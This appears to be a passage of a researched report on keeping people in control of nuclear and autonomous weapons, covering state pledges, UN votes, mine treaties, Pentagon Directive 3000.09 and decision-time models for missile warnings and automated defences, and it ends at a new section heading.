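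The deadline result is harder to dismiss because it compares a model with itself. If a model's caution depends on having plenty of time, tests without time pressure will make it look safer than it would be as an adviser during a missile warning. However, none of the three studies asked a model to assess a false warning, so they do not show whether a model would have doubted the five missiles on Petrov's screen.

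## Written rules on human control of weapons

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised in writing to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as AI is added to the systems around them. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The promises are short and their wording differs, so a government could automate much of the work around a launch and still keep some of its promises.

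Governments have also written rules for other weapons that act without a person's approval, beginning with sea mines in 1907. Those rules have been in force during wars, so they give better evidence of how well governments keep such promises.

### What the nuclear pledges cover

The table below uses wording that the Arms Control Association has collected. The last column applies the four stages described earlier: sensing, assessment, decision and execution.

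| Date | Who | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Control of the weapons, with no stage named |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Assessment, decision and execution |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
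| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| November 2025 | China | People "take the ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons | Responsibility and control, with no stage named |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decision, perhaps including decisions short of use |
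| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop, "in all cases", for informing and executing decisions | Assessment, decision and execution |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | Unclear |

Pakistan has said it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France also endorsed the broader "informing and executing" wording at a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI.

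The next table applies three of the wordings to five imaginary systems.

| System | "The decision to use" (2024) | "Informing and executing" (2022) | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software deletes a suspected false track before any officer sees it | Kept | Broken, if the deletion is "critical" | Kept |
| Software recommends one strike plan and the president approves it | Kept | Kept, if people checked the evidence and the advice | Kept |
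| The president orders a launch and software fires the missiles without crews | Kept | Broken | Probably broken |
| Software counts down and fires unless the president cancels | Arguable, since a veto is a kind of control | Probably broken | Unclear |
| Leaders switch on an automatic trigger in a crisis, and it fires after their deaths | Arguable, since they decided in advance | Broken | Unclear |

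Under the 2024 wording, a government could automate the whole process except the leader's yes or no. The 2022 wording rules out much more, but how much depends on what counts as "critical". A government that wanted to automate the filtering of radar data could say that filtering is routine and that only the final assessment is critical. No treaty or agreed guideline settles this question.

Section 1638 is hard to apply to an automatic launch because it concerns how people carry out the president's decisions. If the president has not decided anything, there is arguably nothing to carry out. A lawyer could answer that switching on the trigger was itself the decision, so a launch without further human action would violate the policy. Congress also wrote that AI "should not" compromise the principle, which is weaker than a prohibition.

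The American wording of May 2026 is the strictest. The Pentagon defines "in the loop" as requiring an operator's authorisation, so neither the countdown nor the trigger would qualify. But the May 2026 wording comes from a national report that the government submitted before a conference, and a later administration could replace it in its own report.

AI already helps to inform decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the current commander of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. This does not necessarily break the pledge, which requires human control and involvement but does not exclude software. However, the pledge now depends on how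 carefully officers check the software's output.

These pledges are political commitments that bind only the governments that made them, and none provides for inspections or penalties. Section 1638 is firmer because it is an act of Congress, which a president cannot repeal alone. No war has tested the pledges, because since 2022 no state has come close enough to using nuclear weapons for outsiders to see whether it kept its pledge.

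### The votes on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of the NC3 systems themselves. This goes further than the 2022 pledge because it omits the word "critical", so it would also apply to routine filtering. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

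According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted for a resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states thus voted against the resolution, including the three that had promised such control in 2022. The resolution took note of the British and French pledge.

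The vote is weak evidence that these governments want to automate a launch, since the United States repeated its pledge in stronger words five months later. They probably did not want an assembly of mostly non-nuclear states to tell them how to run their command systems. American diplomats gave a similar reason for opposing a broader resolution on military AI that year. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, they objected to starting down a path towards "a global governance regime" for the technology.

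American policy changed quickly. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that only North Korea and Russia voted against a committee draft on military AI in 2024. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting no, while 167 states voted in favour.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

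Two conferences in 2026 did little to close this divide. The United States, Russia and France had included their pledges in national reports for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December the 75 members of a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). The states at the conference had already given up nuclear weapons, so the rule they asked for would apply only to states that were absent.

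### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi was the first of its kind between the two countries, and the Chinese and American governments' summaries of the meeting made the same point. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) said it was unclear whether talks would follow. China had resisted negotiations on nuclear arms, and the two governments' first formal talks on AI, in May 2024, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions.

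Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

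VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reported that The Epoch Times had asked the White House for more information but had not received an answer by publication. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

Bessent's account covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much less precise. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, which neither navy is likely to give up, while "major military actions" would not cover such weapons. He also said that people should be "involved", which is a weaker requirement than control, because an officer could switch on a system, leave the room and still have been involved. Until the two governments publish a text, the 2024 statement remains the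 firmer commitment.

Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that leaders need to define clearly which decisions must stay with people. Otherwise, he said, commanders under pressure in a war could start relying on the machine's recommendations. A rule that only requires a person to be involved would not prevent this tendency, known as automation bias.

### Sea mines that had to disarm themselves

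A naval contact mine explodes when a ship hits it, so no person chooses the target. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, where they stayed dangerous after the fighting ended. China, which had been neutral, told the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII on automatic submarine contact mines. Article 1 had three rules:

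- An unanchored mine had to become harmless no more than one hour after the person who laid it lost control of it.
- An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo had to become harmless once it had missed its target.

The convention allowed a mine to explode without anyone's approval, but limited how long it could do so after its owner lost control of it. The mine had to disarm itself because nobody would be there to do it. This is an early example of asymmetric automation, since a sailor had to lay the mine but a mechanism could make it safe.

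Other parts of the convention were weaker. An anchored mine that stayed on its cable could remain live, although governments promised to do their utmost to make such mines harmless after a limited time and, once military needs allowed, to tell shipping where they were. Countries whose mines did not meet the rules agreed to convert them as soon as possible, with no deadline. Another article banned laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose.

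The convention applied only if every country in a war had joined it. Russia never signed, so when it entered the First World War in 1914, the convention did not formally apply to any of the fighting. Germany was laying mines off the English coast within days of the outbreak, and a British cruiser, HMS Amphion, sank after hitting them on 6 August. Both sides went on to lay well over 100,000 mines, including large fields in open waters that neutral ships used. The convention had no inspectors or penalties, so the main way to enforce it was to retaliate, generally by laying more mines.

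In 1939 Germany began using magnetic mines, which detect a ship's steel hull and explode without touching it. The 1907 convention covered "contact" mines, so a lawyer could argue that it did not apply to magnetic mines. Its drafters could have covered any mine that explodes without a person's decision, but they described the trigger that existed at the time.

The humanitarian principles behind Convention VIII lasted better than its rules. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the American mining of Nicaraguan harbours two years earlier, that a state breaches those principles if it lays mines where foreign ships have a right to pass and gives no warning. The duty to warn shipping therefore survived both world wars as a legal standard, though the United States did not accept the judgment.

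### The landmine ban and the states that left it

The Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, covers mines on land and is much stricter. It defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Member states may never use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines, even in self-defence.

The treaty's definition depends on who sets off the explosion. The Claymore, a common American mine that fires steel balls in one direction, can be triggered by a tripwire or a hand-held switch. The treaty forbids using it with a tripwire, because the victim sets it off, but allows it if a soldier watches the area and presses the switch. The explosive and the injuries are the same in both cases, but the soldier has a chance to notice that the person approaching is a civilian.

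This makes the treaty an autonomy cap on a very simple machine, but it also has many features of a capability cap. Members had to destroy their stockpiles within four years, clear mined land within ten, report every year on their progress and pass domestic laws to punish violations. They may also send a fact-finding mission to a member suspected of cheating. Because the treaty bans the mines themselves as well as their use, a member cannot keep a stockpile and promise not to use it.

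The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Russia has used these mines widely in Ukraine, which is a member. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Ukrainian forces also appeared to have scattered them around the city of Izium while Russia occupied it. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines. Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war.

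The treaty does not provide for suspension. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only when the war is over. The drafters had anticipated that a country would most want to leave during a war. Ukraine still announced that it would no longer follow the treaty, and other members have little means of making it comply.

States at peace could legally withdraw. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five countries border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not safely give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from disarmament campaigners, listed such withdrawals among the worrying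 developments around the UN's 2025 disarmament debates.

These governments' reason was that an enemy was not bound by the same limit. They did not have to argue that mines had become better at telling a soldier from a child, and a better-designed rule about triggers would not have addressed their concern. The treaty still left one practical obstacle, because a country that had destroyed its stockpile had to buy or make new mines before laying any.

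### Directive 3000.09

According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), an autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a preset description of its target, so the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. An antipersonnel mine comes close to being such a weapon, because its preset target is anything heavy enough to set it off.

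The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon has never specified what level is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service points out that such judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised enough judgement without seeing the particular vehicle the weapon destroys.

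The directive's review requirement is more concrete. Under the 2023 version, the Pentagon's policy chief, its head of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the military fields it, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the Pentagon's head of acquisition. The weapon must also pass realistic tests, and its designers must reduce the chance that it escapes its operators' control.

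Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

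The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive, which sets American policy on autonomous weapons, does not apply to cyber operations, unguided munitions or mines, even though mines are the simplest weapons that strike without a person choosing the target.

The directive does not ban any category of weapon. The military could lawfully build a weapon that selects and kills people without human supervision if the senior officials approved it. The directive is best understood as an internal approval process. It applies only to the American military, the Pentagon itself enforces it, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. It has lasted through three changes of president, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the military has followed it in combat, because armed forces rarely disclose how involved a person was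 in an individual attack.

Pentagon policy is moving towards more autonomy. According to Frudd, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to preserve human judgement, accountability and skills as the military adopts AI. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but Congress had not passed either bill by late November.

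### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols limit weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind the states that joined it, but the members decide by consensus, so a single government can block it.

Support outside that forum has been large and steady. In 2023, 164 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, with five against and eight abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Russia and India among the opponents and China among those abstaining. In October 2026, after three years of growing use of these weapons in war, 163 states backed a resolution that went further and called for negotiations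 on an instrument.

The hardest part has been agreeing on what human control means. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that human control was an important constraint, but it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into an international agreement because international law does not define it. It raised the same objection to "predictability" and "explainability". Russia has a point, since two governments could agree to "meaningful human control" and mean very different things by it. But it has shown little interest in a text that would define the term.

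In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, in talks led by the Netherlands. The text was still unpublished when Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that Washington, Moscow and governments allied with them had tried to water it down. Brazil, Ireland and Norway wanted treaty negotiations to start in November.

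The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Around 100 countries supported new rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding ones, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as dragging out the talks to prevent stricter limits. Ukraine, which is using large numbers of drones to defend itself, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol.

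The states compromised by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted governments to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

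The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Governments drew a similar line for landmines: the 1997 treaty bans mines set off by people but leaves anti-vehicle mines to looser rules. The withdrawals from that treaty are a warning for the ICRC's plan. The countries that felt most threatened left first, and the states now resisting a protocol on autonomous weapons include some of the largest arms producers.

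Until a protocol exists, the general laws of war apply. Anyone using an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. These laws bind every state, and courts can punish individuals for serious violations, but the laws do not require a person to approve each attack. Campaigners say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

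### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute over autonomous weapons with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million, but the company's terms of use ruled out certain military applications. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to seek contracts allowing "any lawful use" of AI, and the next month he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept such terms.

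Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He held to two limits: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

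Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for weapons without human involvement but would not let a company decide which lawful uses were acceptable. Their argument has some force, because elected governments normally set military policy and a supplier's conditions could hinder the armed forces in an emergency. But US law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons and the directive allows them after review, so "any lawful use" would have included the weapons that officials said they had no plans for.

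The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally applies to firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

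OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It published a clause that bars the military from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause may forbid very little by itself, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which is a looser standard than control. As a further safeguard, OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

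Anthropic's limit bound only its own customers, through a contract, and the Pentagon could avoid it by buying from someone else, so Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer when it kept the limit. OpenAI's cloud-only restriction is a technical barrier that does not depend on what the Pentagon considers appropriate. But it also lasts only as long as the contract, and a drone with a good enough connection could still take instructions from a distant server.

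## How short decision times push humans out

A rule that keeps a person in charge of a weapon works only if that person has time to decide. An incoming missile takes a fixed time to arrive, and sensors, officers and launch crews use up much of it. When almost no time is left for the decision, planners have to automate the response, give up responding in time, or find more time.

### The time budget

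Suppose a president wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The time left to decide is

$$T = F - (d + a + s + l + e)$$

where $F$ is the flight time of the incoming missile. The other terms are the minutes needed to detect the missile ($d$), assess the warning ($a$), send the order ($s$), launch ($l$) and let the departing missiles escape the coming explosions ($e$).

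*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, gives most of these figures. A satellite reports the launch after about two minutes, and computers take another 30 seconds to judge whether it is a threat. Radar confirmation takes three to seven minutes more. NORAD's commander then needs about 30 seconds to tell the president how confident he is. By then, six to ten minutes have passed since the launch.

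Marsh allowed three minutes for officers to send the order and crews to check it and fire. She thought six minutes was more realistic, because people receiving a real launch order would feel shock and denial. The table subtracts her warning times and four estimates of the time needed after the decision.

| Time needed after the decision | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
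|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (Marsh's minimum) | 17–21 minutes to decide | 0–3 minutes |
| 6 minutes (Marsh's realistic figure) | 14–18 minutes | None |
| 7 minutes (RAND, 1975, including the climb to high altitude) | 13–17 minutes | None |
| 15 minutes (McDonnell Douglas) | 5–9 minutes | None |

The McDonnell Douglas figure includes the eleven minutes for crew action that Blair disputed. According to the National Security Archive, the contractor's analysts noted that six minutes had once been enough. Air Force doctrine had lengthened the interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the crews had finished their preparations. The Air Force could therefore recover some of the disputed minutes by changing its doctrine.

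No such change leaves the president enough time in a submarine attack. The only other way to save much time is to skip the radar confirmation, which would give the president about six minutes to decide if the launch took three. But the president would then be relying on one type of sensor, so the shorter flight time reduces the available evidence before it forces people out of the decision.

A crisis also reduces the sensor evidence needed for an attack warning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so if intelligence already pointed to an attack, one faulty sensor could trigger that warning. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure during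 a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

### How many alarms outlast the clock

If officers take $m$ minutes on average to resolve an alarm, a simple model puts the share still unresolved after $T$ minutes at

$$S(T) = e^{-T/m}$$

With $m = 3$, about 2% of alarms are unresolved after 12 minutes, and 13.5% after six. Halving the time raises the unresolved share to its square root, and each minute cut adds more unresolved alarms than the one before.

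The number of alarms also matters. According to Marsh's figures, NORAD held 255 conferences in 1983 to evaluate possible threats, an average of about 21 a month. The next table covers a hypothetical month-long crisis with alarms at that rate.

| Time to decide | Share unresolved | Unresolved alarms in the month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1.8% | 0.4 | 32% |
| 6 minutes | 13.5% | 2.8 | 94% |
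| 3 minutes | 37% | 7.7 | Over 99% |

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate that, if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

The weak point is the assumption that an unresolved alarm leads to war. Marsh objected that an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey made retaliation automatic once an alarm outlasted the deadline, when leaders can let the deadline pass. She made the same objection to a model by Bernard Bereanu, in which each side's warning system triggers that side's missiles and then the other side's warning system. Marsh also thought that counting every conference as a false alarm exaggerated the danger, because conferences had become more frequent partly due to more sensitive sensors, more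 Soviet missile tests and new rules for calling them.

Barrett and colleagues included the leader's choice in their calculation. For a crisis, they treated every probability of launching from 0 to 100% as equally likely, since no relevant case existed. For calmer times they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not launch. In the preprint of their paper, the median estimate of the probability of an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm is 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

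Those results depend heavily on guesses. The false-alarm data are from 1977 to 1983, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the exponential rule against measured resolution times. The rule assumes that an alarm that has puzzled officers for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one, but officers probably clear the easy alarms first. If nine in ten alarms take two minutes on average and the rest average twelve, the mean is still three minutes. But compared with the exponential rule, the share unresolved after 12 minutes doubles to about 4%, while the share after six minutes falls to about 10%. Extra time still helps, though less than the simple model suggests.

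In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that governments should use calculations of this kind to regulate AI in nuclear command. They say a human in the loop is not enough to keep the risk low, because the person may trust the software too much or have no time to check it. They propose a ceiling on the chance of an accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year, and would let states choose how to stay below it. They took the idea from civil nuclear regulation, where in 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

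Unlike a promise of human control, a ceiling would force governments to ask how often the human check fails. However, Barrett and colleagues' median estimate is 90,000 times the proposed ceiling, and the top of their range is 350 times the bottom, so no government could convincingly show that it complied. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may be impossible, but think that trying to make them would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

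### Weapons that fire by themselves

A warship's crew can have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile. Because of the Earth's curve, a radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 35 seconds at 800 metres a second.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, is a ship's last defence against missiles. It can hit a missile only in roughly the last kilometre and a half of its approach, which a fast missile covers in two seconds. Nobody could approve each shot in that time, so the crew switches the gun to automatic, and it then searches, tracks and fires by itself. The operator is "on the loop" and can in principle stop the gun, but the decision that matters is when to switch it to automatic.

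That decision can go wrong either way. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft instead of the practice target the aircraft was towing. Both crew members survived.

The Aegis system, which connects a warship's radars to longer-range missiles, allows more human choice. Officers can write rules in advance about the speed, height and direction of objects the ship may attack, and choose how much the system does by itself. In its most automatic setting, it fires at anything that fits the rules unless a person intervenes. Directive 3000.09 exempts such supervised defences from its senior review. Removing the human is easiest to justify here because the targets are usually missiles and the ship may be sunk if it waits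 to fire.

The Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, is used against both missiles and crewed aircraft, which makes automation more dangerous. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery's radar, and that the aircraft had not answered an electronic identification check. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to consult anyone else.

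The crew were in the loop and still fired. According to the British summary, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The false alarm lasted slightly longer than the time they had to decide.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently only as a precaution, but they were in automatic mode and fired at once.

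The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It noted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. The Army had prepared for attacks that would leave crews little time to decide, but Iraq launched few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny rate of misidentification was likely to kill friendly aircrews. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

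### Drones that lose their pilot

Jamming can take control away from a person even when there is time to decide. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links of small attack drones, and a pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres. Developers have responded with software that lets the pilot select a target on the screen and steers the drone to it if the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is a wartime estimate, and developers have reasons to advertise success, but an army would find even a much smaller gain hard to refuse.

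A person still chooses the target, and the software takes over only the execution stage. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. This loss of control is small when the drone flies itself for five seconds. It grows if the drone loses sight of the target and has to find it again, because the software must then judge whether the vehicle it finds is the same one. If the drone searches an area for any vehicle of a given type, the software also selects the target.

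Armies can also keep a human pilot in control by protecting the link between pilot and drone. Both sides in Ukraine use drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it lets the pilot see the target until impact. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to automate, but it does not force them to.

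### Interceptors for the American missile shield

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defence for the United States, later named Golden Dome. The order called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles in their boost phase, while their engines are still burning. In this phase a missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

Marsh puts the boost phase at several hundred seconds. If it lasts 240 seconds, and detection and evaluation take the 150 seconds she allows, 90 seconds remain. An interceptor 500 kilometres away that averages 6 kilometres a second would take 83 seconds to arrive, leaving the person in charge seven seconds to decide. Newer satellites can report faster, but some newer missiles also burn out sooner, so a commander would probably have to authorise interceptions in advance or let the system fire on its own.

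A later interception leaves far more time to decide. By Marsh's figures, the warheads then coast through space for about 1,000 seconds. The existing interceptors in Alaska and California attack during this phase, and their crews can decide whether to fire. The choice of when to intercept therefore largely determines whether a person can take part in the decision, before anyone writes a rule about human control.

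Firing an interceptor in response to a false alarm does much less harm than firing a nuclear missile, so a lower probability of attack is enough to justify firing one. But a mistaken interception can still be dangerous. If a space-based interceptor were fired at a Russian or Chinese satellite launch mistaken for an attack, it would destroy another nuclear power's rocket, possibly near that country's territory and during a crisis.

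### Measures that buy time

The simple model depends only on the ratio $T/m$, so resolving alarms twice as fast helps as much as having twice as long to decide. Better sensors can speed this up by producing clearer tracks. Marsh notes that a satellite and a radar may place the same launch in different spots, so that one missile looks like two, and that debris can make four or five missiles look like 30. Faster software gives leaders more time only if planners do not use the saved minutes for a later warning or a more complicated response.

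Governments can also lengthen missile flight times. Wallace and colleagues called for the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times. Barrett and colleagues modelled the milder step of keeping missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median risk fell from 0.9% a year to 0.5% if one country did this credibly and to 0.3% if both did. It is difficult to prove where submarines are without making them easier to attack. A country could also exploit the other's trust by bringing its submarines close for a surprise strike.

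Lower alert levels slow the response. NTI has raised the idea of taking American and Russian weapons off "prompt-launch" status. George W. Bush warned as a presidential candidate that high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive, neither changed the posture as president, perhaps to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

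The usual objection to taking nuclear forces off alert is that a country might rush to strike first if it saw its rival returning to alert in a crisis. Podvig responds that forces could go on and off alert secretly, so that an attacker never knows when they are off. In Barrett and colleagues' model, keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time cuts the risk roughly in half. But crises account for a third to a half of the estimated risk, depending on whether one uses the median or the mean, and in a crisis both governments would probably return their forces to full alert.

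The United States has an interest in how much time Russian leaders have to decide, as well as its own. Barrett and colleagues estimated that Russian leaders would most likely have 11 minutes to judge a confirmed land-based attack and almost no time to judge a missile from a nearby submarine. A summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) of a later paper by Barrett recommends that Washington consider making its forces less threatening to Russia's ability to retaliate. It also recommends reducing the chance that Russia switches on Perimeter, which was partly meant to relieve pressure on Russian leaders.

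Survivable forces remove the deadline. A submarine hidden at sea does not have to fire before warheads land on Nebraska, and its commander can wait hours for an order. The government still needs a command system that survives to send that order. Money and engineering can help build and protect one, but they cannot lengthen the flight time of a missile launched from nearby.

If enough of its weapons and command links would survive an attack, a government could promise never to launch on a warning alone. An enemy could not verify the promise and might doubt it. The main effect would be at home, where the military could drop launch on warning from its war plans and drills, and an unresolved alarm would no longer force a decision. China kept its missiles off alert for decades, but since 2021 the Pentagon has reported that it is moving towards launch on warning, with new silos and early-warning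 satellites.

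## Aviation systems that override the pilot

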